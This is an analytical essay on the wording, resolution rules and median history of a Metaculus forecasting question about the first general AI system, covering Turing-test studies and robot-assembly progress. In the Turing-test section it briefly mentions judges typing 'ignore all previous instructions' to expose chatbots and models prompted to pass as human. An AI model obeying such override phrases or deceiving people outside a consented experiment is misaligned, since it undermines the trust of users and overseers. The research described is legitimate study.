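# Objections to How Metaculus Defines the First General AI System in Its Forecasting Question

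## What the question asks and how it would be settled

Metaculus is a website where people submit probability forecasts about future events and earn scores for accuracy. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started it. The site combines the forecasts on each question into a community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. In a prediction market, by contrast, users buy and sell shares, and the price serves as the forecast.

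In August 2020 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI timelines, opened a question on the site called *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* About 1,900 people have forecast on it. In early December 2026 the community median was 15 April 2030, and people often quote that median as the date when forecasters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly a person's range of abilities. The question's criteria are narrower. A single system has to do well in a long conversation test and on a multiple-choice exam, build a model car and solve programming problems.

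In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours calls that list both too stringent, because robotics lags behind the rest of AI, and not stringent enough, because a system could pass without being able to do most remote jobs or help automate science. Judging either criticism requires reading the question's wording closely, and the wording is odder than most people who quote the date probably realise.

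### Why the definition had to be checkable

Metaculus can score a forecast only if people agree afterwards on what happened. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a test credited to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock: a clairvoyant should be able to say definitively whether the event took place. "When will AGI arrive?" fails this test because two clairvoyants who saw the same 2035 could still disagree about what counts as AGI. The usual remedy is operationalization, which means replacing the vague idea with conditions that someone can check.

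Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, had already tried this in January 2020 (Anthony is Aguirre's user name). Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the text, including Aguirre's reason for asking. Expert surveys disagreed wildly. In one of them half of AI researchers gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, while a fifth put the even-odds date at 2100 or later. Aguirre hoped that forecasters could narrow the spread, and set four tests for a "weakly general" system:

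- It can hold a conversation well enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a Turing test contest.
- It scores at least 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
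- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explores all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

According to the question text, a typical college-educated person should find all the listed tests easy. Forecasters soon pointed out that the list poorly matched what people usually mean by AGI, and Barnett drafted a harder one. His tests need only be "completable by at least some humans", and many intelligent people would fail them.

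### The four conditions

Manifold, a play-money betting site, copied the full text of Barnett's question into a mirror question with the same title. Its first condition is a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges chat with the machine and with human participants, exchanging text, images and audio files as in an ordinary messaging app. The judges are told to ask difficult questions and expose the machine as an impostor. The system must pass "reliably", but passing this test or a sufficiently similar one once is enough, if Metaculus administrators think the test is well designed. People still disagree about how hard such a test is.

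The second condition requires the system to have "general robotic capabilities", which it shows by assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. The engineers may give it suitable actuators. A single demonstration is again enough. Critics disagree about whether this task belongs in the list.

The third condition requires the system to average at least 90 percent on a multiple-choice exam, now known as MMLU, that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. The exam covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with four options per question.

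Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues also built APPS, the coding benchmark behind the fourth condition. It sorts its problems into introductory, interview and competition levels, and Barnett's question uses the interview problems. The threshold is 90 percent top-1 strict accuracy. The model gets one answer per problem ("top-1"), and a program counts only if it passes every test case ("strict"). When the benchmark came out in 2021, the best model solved fewer than one in a hundred interview problems by this measure.

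AI systems already meet the knowledge condition in its current form. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, ranked Sarvam-105B fifth on MMLU in June 2026 with 90.6 percent, so at least five models met the threshold. The coding condition is harder to judge because no one seems to have published a score of 90 percent on the interview problems. Current models would very probably reach it, but developers now use other coding tests and have little reason to run this one.

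This raises the objection that if laboratories stop publishing these numbers, nobody can show that a system meets the conditions. They plausibly could stop. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months, and a saturated test no longer distinguishes one product from another. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tests* describes a tester replacing such benchmarks with harder tests, including a set of 71 unpublished physics problems on which the best model at the time scored 11.6 percent.

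Both datasets are public, so anyone with access to a model can test it on them, and a university group could produce the missing APPS figure without asking the developer. At worst, the missing figure would delay the question's resolution.

Public datasets raise a different problem, because questions and answers that have been online for years end up in training data, where a model can memorise them. Aguirre's question guards against this by capping the number of SAT exams a system may have seen. Barnett's conditions set no such cap for MMLU or APPS, so on a literal reading a memorised answer counts as much as one the model worked out.

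In addition to the four conditions, the question has a unified-system clause. The system must be integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question, or report its progress and name objects while it assembles the car. This rules out a set of specialised programs combined just to meet the conditions. Barnett took the clause almost word for word from Aguirre's question, including the remark that it isn't meant to require introspection as an extra skill. Forecasters still argue about how much integration it requires.

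Because one system has to do everything, the date can't come before the last of the four tests falls. Write $T$ for the resolution date and $T_1, \dots, T_4$ for the dates on which some system first passes each test. Then

$$T \ge \max(T_1, T_2, T_3, T_4),$$

and the unified-system clause can push $T$ later still. With the exam behind us and the coding problems very probably within reach, the community median is now in practice a forecast about the conversation test, the robot and their combination in one system.

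### Three routes to resolution

In the text that Manifold copied, the question resolves by whichever of three routes comes first.

The plainest way to settle the question is to demonstrate directly that one system meets all four conditions, but this still requires judgment from Metaculus administrators. They decide whether a Turing test was well designed, whether some other test was similar enough, what counts as equivalent to a Ferrari kit, and whether the finished model is satisfactory. Two reasonable administrators could disagree about whether a robot that assembled a bookcase had met the condition.

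The second route is a "confident credible statement" by the developers that an existing system is able to satisfy the criteria. In principle, a company's announcement could therefore settle the question without anyone running a Turing test or having the system assemble a model car. The announcement would have to address these criteria, so a chief executive's declaration that the company has built AGI would not be enough by itself. Metaculus runs separate questions on declarations of that kind. One asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, and Metaculus resolved it as No. The administrators would also have to believe the developers' claim for it to count as credible.

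The wording is still weak by Metaculus's own standards. Under the site's approval checklist, moderators should avoid questions that depend on somebody saying particular words, because speakers under pressure choose vague phrases, which leads to disputes. This guidance is meant for reluctant speakers, such as a losing candidate who won't concede. An AI company may instead feel pressure to impress investors, which would make a loose claim more likely and the administrators' judgement of credibility more important.

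The third route is a majority vote of a committee of three: Barnett and two AI experts whom Barnett picks "in good faith". In Aguirre's question, a similar panel votes only if people contest whether a system qualifies. In Barnett's, the vote is enough by itself, so two people could settle the question without a demonstration or a developer's statement. This fits poorly with the current guidelines, which say question authors should have no authority over resolution. Metaculus now appoints Resolution Councils for its most important questions, and Barnett's committee looks like an early version of one. Barnett has also lost some faith in the definition. In a comment known as *Barnettian AGI*, posted under an essay that had borrowed the list, Barnett called it "out of date" and pointed to a newer question that uses only a Turing test.

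Whichever route applies, the resolution date is the day the developers or others first publicly described the system and its capabilities, not the day of the ruling. If a company publishes a report on a system in 2028 and the committee decides in 2030 that the system qualified, the question resolves to the date of the 2028 report.

### Changes to the text

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract between the site and its forecasters. Someone must have rewritten the criteria for Barnett's question at least once after people began forecasting on it. The question opened on 23 August 2020, but its criteria use MMLU, whose paper appeared that September, and APPS, which followed in May 2021. They also specify a "circa-2021" Ferrari kit.

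A later edit loosened the knowledge condition. Manifold's copy of the older version requires at least 75 percent in every MMLU subject as well as a 90 percent average. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which preserves the Metaculus page as it stood on 15 March 2026, requires only the average. A system that scores 40 percent in one subject would fail the older condition but could meet the newer one by averaging about 90.9 percent across the other 56.

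There is a decent case for the change. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) reports errors in more than half of the virology questions checked, and a system can't be expected to score 75 percent on a subject where the answer key is so often wrong. The effect on the median should be small, because the exam was never likely to be the last test a system passed.

The range of dates on the question's scale has also shrunk. In February 2025 the question was due to close on 24 December 2199, and forecasters together put 1.7 percent on a later date. By March 2026 the scale ran only from 2020 to 2079. The guidelines advise against ranges wider than necessary, and few forecasters had detailed views on dates as late as the 2150s. As long as the top end stays open, probability beyond 2079 falls into a single "later" category, and the median, the date by which half the probability has accumulated,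 doesn't change. If the top end were closed, a forecaster who had put 5 percent beyond 2079 would have to spread it over earlier years. That forecaster's median would move earlier, to the old 47.5th percentile, a shift of perhaps a few months.

### How the median has moved

In 2020 the median forecast was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. Recently it has not fallen as steadily as one might expect from that starting point.

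| Date of the record | Median | Years still to go | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | 5.1 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 | Page of Anthony's weak AGI question |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 | Longterm Wiki |
| October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 4.1 | Metaculus |
| Early December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | 3.4 | Metaculus |

Forecasters pushed their predicted date three years further into the future during 2025, then reversed that change during 2026. The latest median is within two weeks of the one from February 2025, so comparing only those two medians would hide both changes in the 22 months between them.

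The uncertainty around the median has also changed. In February 2025, the middle half of the probability lay between October 2026 and April 2038, a span of eleven and a half years. The span widened to almost seventeen years by October 2025, then narrowed to eight and a half in the October 2026 record, from March 2028 to October 2036. The question is still open, although the start of the February 2025 range has now passed.

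Forecasts on the weak AGI question, which has the easier list of requirements, have moved similarly. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, down from 2050 in early 2020. The question had not resolved by the end of January 2026, and by October its median was 3 September 2027.

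## Is the adversarial Turing test a fair condition?

Current systems have yet to meet two of the four conditions, and the conversation test is the vaguer of the two. Barnett doesn't specify the number of judges, their level of expertise or the pass mark. He also doesn't make clear whether the two hours are one judge's time with the machine or the length of the whole session. The Metaculus administrators have to decide all of this.

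The inventor Ray Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029 had much fuller rules. Each of three judges interviews the machine and three people for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours, and the people must be strangers to the judges, according to the rules copied into Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*. The news site Daily Dot reports that the machine has to convince two of the three judges. A three-member committee picks the judges, and Kurzweil explains in *A Wager on the Turing Test* that each bettor fills one of its seats, so neither side can choose a lenient or hostile panel alone.

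Requiring a system to pass "reliably" is consistent with accepting a single demonstration if one pass is the agreed evidence of reliability. But one pass is poor evidence when nobody limits the number of attempts. A system that passes 30 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance of at least one pass in five tries, and its developer can publicise a pass without disclosing the failures. Administrators could reject such a result if they knew about the failures.

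### Barnett's replacement and its pass mark

Barnett called the four-part definition "out of date", arguing that the newer question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), defined AGI more clearly and thoroughly. It specifies the conversation test in much more detail.

"Long" means the machine talks with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means all the judges and all the confederates (the people the judges compare with the machine) have expert knowledge of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means the judges try in good faith to unmask the machine while the confederates try to prove they are human. The machine passes if at least 50 percent of the judges rate it more human than at least 20 percent of the confederates.

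That pass mark is lower than it looks. Suppose there are five confederates, so that each judge ranks six participants from most to least human. Twenty percent of five is one, so the AI satisfies a judge unless it comes last. A judge who can't tell the participants apart and ranks them at random will put the AI last one time in six, and will therefore put it above at least one confederate five times in six. In general, with $n$ confederates the AI must beat $k = \lceil 0.2n \rceil$ of them, and a judge ranking at random lets it through with probability

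$$P = 1 - \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

If judges can't tell the AI from the human confederates, its chance of passing is about 83 percent with five confederates. With six, the chance drops to 71 percent because the AI has to beat two people instead of one, and with a single confederate it is 50 percent. The organisers can therefore make the test easier or harder by choosing how many people to invite.

An AI can also pass while quite easy to spot. If each judge has a 50% chance of ranking it last out of six, three times the rate of guessing, it still has at least a 50% chance of satisfying half the panel. So passing under these rules falls well short of showing that experts can't tell the AI from a person.

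A good reason for a low bar, though, is that small panels give noisy results. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a 2023 essay about the contest named in the weak AGI question, describes a final with four judges, each comparing one bot with one person, in which the winner had to fool half of them. The essay points out that even a perfect bot would sometimes lose by chance. If each judge can only guess, the bot would fool fewer than two of the four 31 percent of the time. With four judges and five confederates, Barnett's rule would fail a perfect imitator less than 2 percent of the time.

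Barnett's replacement question makes the test clearer, but it can resolve only if someone holds such a test and a credible published document reports that an AI passed it. The general AI question can also resolve on a developer's statement.

### How near the experiments have come

The best-known evidence comes from the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026). In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes and then picked the person. The 284 participants, who were students in San Diego and paid volunteers recruited through the site Prolific, played 1,023 games. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did best when a "persona" prompt told it to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Interrogators then picked it over the real person in 73 percent of games. The figure fell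 to 36 percent when the prompt told the model to convince the interrogator but gave it little beyond background information. Interrogators picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 percent of games, which suggests that they weren't merely guessing.

Because five minutes is very short, Jones and Bergen ran a replication in which 205 participants played 396 games of 15 minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. Its successor GPT-5, with the same persona, won 59 percent of its games, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 won 56 percent. LLaMa's result is more informative because it appeared in both studies. It had won 65 percent of the five-minute games among Prolific participants, so its win rate fell by nine points when the time tripled. The drop could be chance, given about 150 games in each study, but it is at least a hint that more time helps the judges. Nobody knows whether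 or how far the trend would continue over two hours.

The general AI question requires a two-hour test, but these interrogators had only 15 minutes, split between two conversations. They were also lay people, and they could only send text messages of up to 300 characters, with no pictures or sound. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest tests of an hour or several hours, with expert participants and rewards for correct answers.

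A Finnish experiment in May 2026 came closer in length. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, set no time limit, and their 36 games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They expected the judges to beat GPT-5.2, since the model had presumably seen far less Finnish than English. Instead, 47 percent of the final verdicts were right, 44 percent were wrong and the rest were undecided. With so few games, judges who could identify the person six times in ten might easily have produced that result.

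The length is also a bit misleading, because the judges were answering someone else's questions during the same session, and half of them asked five questions or fewer. At the pace of Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, a two-hour conversation would have about 175 messages. The Finnish platform also had the model match the length of the human's answer, which removed one clue.

Unlimited time doesn't always favour the machine. In a three-party test of the older GPT-4-Turbo, also with no time limit, judges misidentified the machine in one of 37 games. That test and the Finnish one used different models, prompts and judges, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results came from better models and how much from judges who were easier to fool. Neither test used a panel like Barnett's, made up of experts in how AI fails.

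### Why it might be too strict

Refusals are a familiar sign that a judge is talking to a chatbot. A commenter on one of the Metaculus questions pointed out that a judge can ask how to make chemical weapons, and any mainstream chatbot will respond with a stiff lecture. In theory, a judge could still identify a system this way even if it had overtaken people at everything else.

The chemical weapons example is weaker than it sounds, because a human confederate wouldn't supply the instructions either, and most people don't know them. A judge would recognize the machine by its lecturing tone, which a persona prompt can change. Requests for a slur or a cruel joke are more of a problem, because a person could easily comply and a trained model won't. Confederates who want to prove they're human have a good reason to comply. Jones and Bergen report that Prolific participants were more likely than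 students to ask for taboo remarks, and GPT-4.5 fooled the Prolific participants slightly more often, but the groups differed in too many ways for this to be strong evidence about whether such requests expose a model. A better answer to the objection is that developers choose whether to train a model to refuse. The condition concerns what a system is able to do, and a developer could train a version without the refusals for the test.

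Knowing too much can also give a machine away. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* quotes the bot-maker Steve Worswick, who said that a bot giving the exact population of Norway would seem less human than one with "no idea". The gap between 73 and 36 percent suggests that models needed a lot of help with this. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that models can appear humanlike but are less good at working out how to do so. The Finnish result weakens this conclusion, because Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own instructions and added only the length rule themselves. The model came up with a young Finn who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and avoids lists.

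The deeper objection is that some quirk may always give an AI away. *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test* (Sempere, 2023) is named after the test in the film *Blade Runner*, in which investigators expose androids by asking about certain emotions and memories. Sempere lists weak spots for language models, such as recent news, private shame and pictures made out of text characters, and argues that they may matter very little to a system's economic effect. For example, the image generator DALL-E 2 drew teeth and hands badly, but Sempere was still happy to use one of its pictures as a profile photo.

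Some of those quirks are easy to fix. Jones and Bergen, for instance, put recent news into the prompt. But Sempere's argument requires only one quirk that lasts. Barnett's low pass mark protects an AI from unlucky rankings, but it would not help against such a quirk. If a machine always gets a certain question wrong, expert judges will ask it and all of them will rank the machine last.

There is evidence that software can detect such traces when people miss them. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested software on 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute study. The human interrogators were right in 55 percent of these pairs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 78 percent, and the commercial detector GPTZero in 89 percent. The persona prompt lowered Claude's accuracy to 59 percent but hardly affected GPTZero, which looks for statistical patterns in the wording.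 Barnett's text doesn't forbid judges from using a detector. If administrators allowed it, an AI could fail because of its word frequencies, which have almost nothing to do with whether it can do a scientist's job.

Another objection is that nobody may bother to run the test or train an AI to pass it. Under Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on a high-quality Turing test, one commenter doubts that anyone has scheduled such a test, though someone in the same discussion expects the foundation behind the Kurzweil–Kapor bet to organise one in 2029. Another commenter is sure that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as well as the test requires. That claim looks too strong now that a general-purpose model can pass shorter tests with a page of instructions.

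A developer's statement could stand in for the test, but a company may not want to say publicly that its product can deceive determined judges for two hours. Administrators would also need some reason to believe the statement, and shorter tests by outside researchers seem most likely to provide one.

### Why it might be too lenient

An AI's result can depend a good deal on whom the organisers recruit for the panel, since a weak panel makes the test easier. In the five-minute games, LLaMa with its persona won 45 percent of the time against students and 65 percent against Prolific participants. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students may have done better because they could ask about campus slang and lunch spots.

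Expertise alone may not make judges accurate. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between interrogators' accuracy and their self-rated knowledge of language models. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried tricks such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few did either. In Finland, the judges' most damaging habit was to treat colloquial language as proof of a human author. In 23 rounds where they gave that reason, they were right twice and wrong 15 times. A judge who had spent an afternoon with the model beforehand would probably have avoided this mistake. Barnett's "informed" requirement is therefore the most valuable change in the replacement, since the general AI question instructs judges to be difficult but doesn't require them to know how.

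The other complaint is that passing the test may not lead to anything. It came up in January 2023, when the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) used an adversarial Turing test to define AGI. The AI had to compete with a person in the top 5 percent for general knowledge who could consult experts, and at least half the judges had to rate it more human than at least a third of the confederates. With five confederates, a judge ranking at random would pass the AI two times in three, so this test is somewhat harder to pass than Barnett's.

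In a comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023), aogara thought the definition could be wrong in both directions. The comment accepted Sempere's point about quirks, but also argued that an AI might pass the test and still have little economic effect, because of regulation or because it cost more than human labour. It might also pose no great danger, if it had no goals of its own or couldn't overpower anyone. Aogara would have preferred forecasts of economic growth or of catastrophe itself. Sempere replied that GDP also misses a lot of value, such as Wikipedia's.

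Yagudin's main reply was that Samotsvety had told its forecasters to read the definition "in spirit" and ignore the edge cases. This is reasonable for a small group stating its opinion, but the eight forecasters' even-odds dates ranged from 2034 to 2060, and nobody can tell how much of that spread came from different views about AI and how much from different readings of the definition. Aogara made a similar point in response, that the concept everyone was trying to describe "breaks down in important ways". This approach doesn't work on Metaculus, because forecasters there are scored against the question's exact wording.

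The objection about impact is correct, but it would apply to almost any test of ability, because whether firms adopt a system depends on prices and laws that no test can measure. The objection is a reason not to read the date as a forecast of economic change, but it only weakly supports changing the test.

### How much of the date depends on it

In October 2025 the median forecast on Barnett's replacement question was 10 May 2029, from 175 forecasters. That implies only a little over a 50 percent chance of a pass before 2030. On *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett 2020), which concerns the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, 525 forecasters gave an 85 percent chance by the same deadline. Different people answered the two questions, and the pass marks differ, but the obvious explanation is that forecasters expect expert judges to be much harder to fool.

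At about that time, the median on the general AI question was June 2033, four years later than the median for the replacement. Some gap is expected, because the last of several uncertain dates usually falls later than any one of them. But the replacement is probably the harder conversation test, and forecasters still expected an AI to pass it well before one system met all four conditions. Much of the extra wait must therefore have come from the model car task, or from the rule that the same system has to do it.

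## Are the robot task and the single-system rule fair conditions?

Barnett's model car is a real product, a replica of the Ferrari that Gilles Villeneuve drove in Formula One in 1979. Agora Models' *1979 Ferrari 312 T4* describes a kit of about 450 metal and plastic parts for a 55-centimetre car with working suspension. The "circa-2021" in the condition adds little precision, since Scalemates' *Ferrari 312 T4 F1 1979* dates the kit to 2014 and lists Agora as the third company to sell it.

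### What building the car takes

The instructions have 112 stages, with text and photographs. The last ten, in Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 12*, are mostly for fitting an alternative rear wing and tyres and adding display stands, so the car itself takes about 100 stages.

Even the first stage of assembly, described in Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 01*, is delicate. The builder soaks a thin decal in warm water for 30 seconds, slides it onto the spoiler with tweezers, nudges it into place with a cotton bud and leaves it to dry for several hours. Plastic glue doesn't stick to chrome, so the builder then has to scrape the chrome off the mounting pins without damaging the decals.

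The engine is harder. Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 02* introduces 16 types of screw, the smallest 1.7 millimetres across and 3 millimetres long. Two of the types have the same size, head and colour and differ only in their thread, coarse for plastic and fine for metal. Some parts fit so tightly that the builder may have to widen a hole with a file, and Agora warns against forcing them, but two stages later the crankcase needs a firm push. A person can usually feel whether a part needs filing or a harder push, but a robot needs good touch sensing or some other way to tell. The builder also has to run twelve flexible spark plug leads past the intake pipes and under a flange, each to its own pin.

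Many stages end with a photograph of the correct result, so the builder can check their work against it and fix any mistakes. This also takes some judgement, because in stage 5 the brake disc is meant to be loose until later parts arrive, and a robot that tried to tighten it would create a fault.

Barnett sets no time limit, so a robot could spend months on the car. Barnett also sets no required success rate, and engineers may train the robot on the same kit beforehand. An "equivalent" model also counts, but Barnett doesn't explain whether that means a similar number of parts, equally small parts or equally long instructions. A toy truck with 20 pieces would presumably be too easy. A large wardrobe is harder to judge, because it has long instructions and heavy panels but nothing as fiddly as a spark plug lead.

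### Does manual work belong in the list?

Benjamin Todd, writing for 80,000 Hours, argues that the list is too stringent because robotics is lagging. A critic in an online forum makes a more extreme version of this objection, pointing out that an AI that could automate all knowledge work but couldn't control a robot body would transform the economy and still fail the test.

The same critic grants that some reasonable definitions of AGI require a machine to match people at manual tasks, which is a fair defence of Barnett's choice. Electricians and surgeons do skilled work with their hands, and an AI that can't do any of it is missing a large part of what people can do.

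The objection is much stronger against how people use the date. Someone who wants to know when AI could take over office work should expect that to happen before the question resolves, perhaps years before. *Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, February 2025) named robotics and the coding benchmark as the two conditions furthest from being met. Coding has since improved enormously, while no robot has publicly built the car or anything close to it.

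### How close robots have come

The best evidence so far comes from GR00T 2, a robot-control model that the chipmaker NVIDIA announced in November 2026. It predicts what the robot's camera will see next as well as how the robot should move, which lets it learn from ordinary video of people working. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that NVIDIA trained it on about 403,000 hours of such video and a smaller amount of robot data. In one test, a reasoning model planned and checked the work while GR00T 2 moved the arms and recovered from slips. Together they assembled three kinds of toy, succeeding 97 or 98 times out of 100 with each.

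That is impressive, but the Ferrari is a much longer job. Suppose that a stage of the kit is no harder than one of these toys, which is probably generous, and that a single failed stage ruins the car. At 97.5 percent per stage, the robot's chance of finishing 100 stages is

$$0.975^{100} \approx 0.08.$$

The system would need to succeed at about 99.3 percent of stages to have an even chance of finishing. Alternatively, if it noticed and repaired four out of every five failed stages, only 0.5 percent of stages would remain failed, and its chance of finishing would rise to about 61 percent.

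Other robots also do worse on longer tasks. In *BrickCraft-Duo* (2026), a two-armed robot built five brick structures after a person had placed the first brick of each. After extra training on its weak skills, its completion rates on the three hardest structures were above 95 percent, but it finished the whole structure in only four, four and three of five attempts. *RoboLab* (2026), a set of 120 simulated tasks, found that general-purpose robot models did worse as tasks got longer. Part of the reason, as *FurnitureVLA* (2026) explains, is that small errors add up and leave the robot in positions unlike any in its training data.

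Precision is a separate problem. Models built to work on many different robots often describe movements in a standard format, which can be too coarse for fine work. *Generalizable Robotic Insertion with World Models* (2026) tested a single model on fitting parts together. After training on 90 assemblies, the model succeeded 55 percent of the time on those and up to 56 percent on assemblies it had never seen.

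On 50 tasks new to the robot, GR00T 2 succeeded 40 percent of the time without demonstrations and 95 percent after five demonstrations of each task, which together took less than three minutes. Barnett's condition has the robot work from written instructions, so the 40 percent figure looks like the fairer comparison. But the condition doesn't forbid demonstrations beforehand, and a developer who wanted to pass would certainly use them.

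None of these robots has done anything like 100 stages of work with tweezers, glue and tiny screws, but researchers are working on the right problems. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes robots practising in simulation to align gears, connect cables and assemble small components. It also describes a new NVIDIA model, RoboTTT, that can draw on about a thousand times more of what it has recently seen and done than earlier models could. If a well-funded team set out to build the car, success before 2030 seems plausible. It is less clear that any team would want to, since a robot that can pack boxes or wire up servers is worth far more than one that can apply decals.

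### One good car is enough

A team that did try would not need a reliable robot, because the condition requires only one good car. A robot with an 8 percent chance of finishing each car would have a slightly better than even chance of finishing at least one in nine attempts. The team could also spend a year training the robot on this kit and nothing else.

Manifold's copy presents the car as an example of "general robotic capabilities", which gives administrators some grounds to refuse such a robot. But a developer could fairly complain if the administrators asked for more than one demonstration.

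An examiner could easily check whether a robot is following instructions or repeating movements it has memorised. The kit comes with two rear wings, two sets of tyres and several sets of nose decals, so the examiner could wait until the day of the test to ask for the Monaco wing with rain tyres. Passing wouldn't prove that the robot could cook or repair a tap, but it would rule out the possibility that it had only memorised how to build one version of the kit.

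Some people think, for similar reasons, that the whole list is too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76 percent chance that its creator would find it absurd to call the winning system AGI. The creator worries that a rigid model that can't develop new abilities for itself could still pass, and suggests judging a system by whether it could in principle run a company or develop new medicines. The market is small and its creator will settle it largely by personal judgment, so the percentage means little. But the worry is reasonable, because none of the four conditions requires a system to keep learning after the tests.

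### What counts as one system?

The unified-system clause is the main protection against a narrow system passing the tests, but people disagree about how well it works. One critic argues that a network trained on just the four tasks would qualify. Engineers could fine-tune an existing language model (train it further on chosen examples) until the same network handled every test. It would have no identifiable car-building part, and it could describe its progress while it worked. Yet it might be poor at everything else, because training a network on one task can make it worse at others.

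A defender of the question replied that the clause demands "a single system applicable to many problems". The defender added that nobody seems to have built a system just to pass the tests, even for the easier list in the weak AGI question, where that might already be possible. The critic answered that the clause doesn't limit how developers train the system. If some forecasters assume such a limit and others don't, they are forecasting different events.

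The critic is right about training, but a network that could do only four things would not be "applicable to many problems". The conversation test also makes such a network unlikely. Judges can ask about anything for two hours, so a system that passes must know a great deal and use language well, but it doesn't have to be equally versatile at physical tasks. The realistic loophole is a good general-purpose chatbot that has also learned to build one car. No system has passed all four tests so far, but this is weak evidence for the defender, since current systems haven't passed the two hardest tests by any method, narrow or general.

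NVIDIA's toy-building arrangement is a harder case because it has two models. The reasoning model could explain an exam answer, name the parts on the table and report how the assembly was going. The clause gives these abilities as examples of being unified, so the pair appears to pass. But GR00T 2 is specialised for movement, so a strict administrator could call the pair a set of specialised sub-systems.

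Dividing the work like this has advantages. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) compared a robot-control model, $\pi_{0.5}$, with a system called Pigey that adds the coordination such models lack. Told to put an eggplant on a plate, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in four of five attempts. When it had to work out which object belonged in ratatouille, it failed all five. Across four tasks that needed such everyday knowledge, $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 0 out of 20 and Pigey scored 20 out of 20.

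It makes more sense to judge unity by what the system can do than by how many networks it contains. If the clause required a single network, the critic's narrow test-passer might qualify while a far more versatile pair of models failed, the opposite of what Barnett wanted. An administrator would have a better reason to object if the developers had connected two models only for the demonstration and the pair could do nothing together beyond the four tests.

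Developers may avoid this argument by letting a general-purpose model control the robot directly. According to 易, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on a benchmark of two-armed tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8 percent on RoboLab's 120 tasks. Astra took 18.56 seconds for each decision, which is far too slow to catch a slipping part. Slowness would matter less for most of the car, because 10,000 decisions at that speed would take about 52 hours and Barnett has set no deadline.

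### The effect of requiring everything at once

Even if each condition is fair by itself, requiring all of them together pushes the date back. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 60 percent chance that an AI will have passed the conversation test by some future year and a 50 percent chance that a robot will have built the car by then. Suppose also that once both are possible, there is an 80 percent chance that one system can do both. We can leave out the exam and the coding problems because they would barely change the result.

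If the two tests are independent, the chance that the question's conditions have been met is

$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.24.$$

They might instead be linked as closely as possible, so that a robot builds the car only in futures where an AI also passes the conversation test. The chance of both is then the smaller of the two figures, 50 percent, and the result is

$$\min(0.6,\, 0.5) \times 0.8 = 0.40.$$

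| What the question requires | Tests independent | Tests as closely linked as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests, passed by one system | 24% | 40% |
| Both tests, passed by any systems | 30% | 50% |
| Conversation test only | 60% | 60% |

Dropping the robot task raises the chance to 60 percent, because the conversation test is then the only one left. This moves the median in this example from after the chosen year to before it. Dropping only the single-system rule makes a much smaller difference.

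The truth is probably between the two columns. Better reasoning models help with both tests, particularly if they also plan the robot's work, as they did in NVIDIA's toy assembly. But robots also need better hands, better touch sensing and more training data, and progress in chatbots doesn't supply those directly. The more closely the two tests are linked, the less the conversation test affects the date. In the right-hand column, a forecaster could raise the chance of passing the conversation test from 60 to 90 percent and the answer would still be 40 percent, because the robot task would still be the limiting condition.

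## What can the date be used for?

People quote the Metaculus date because they want to know when AI will take over office work, speed up science or become hard to control. Few of them care about the test tasks themselves, such as building a model Ferrari. The date helps them only if those developments happen at about the same time as an AI passes the four tests.

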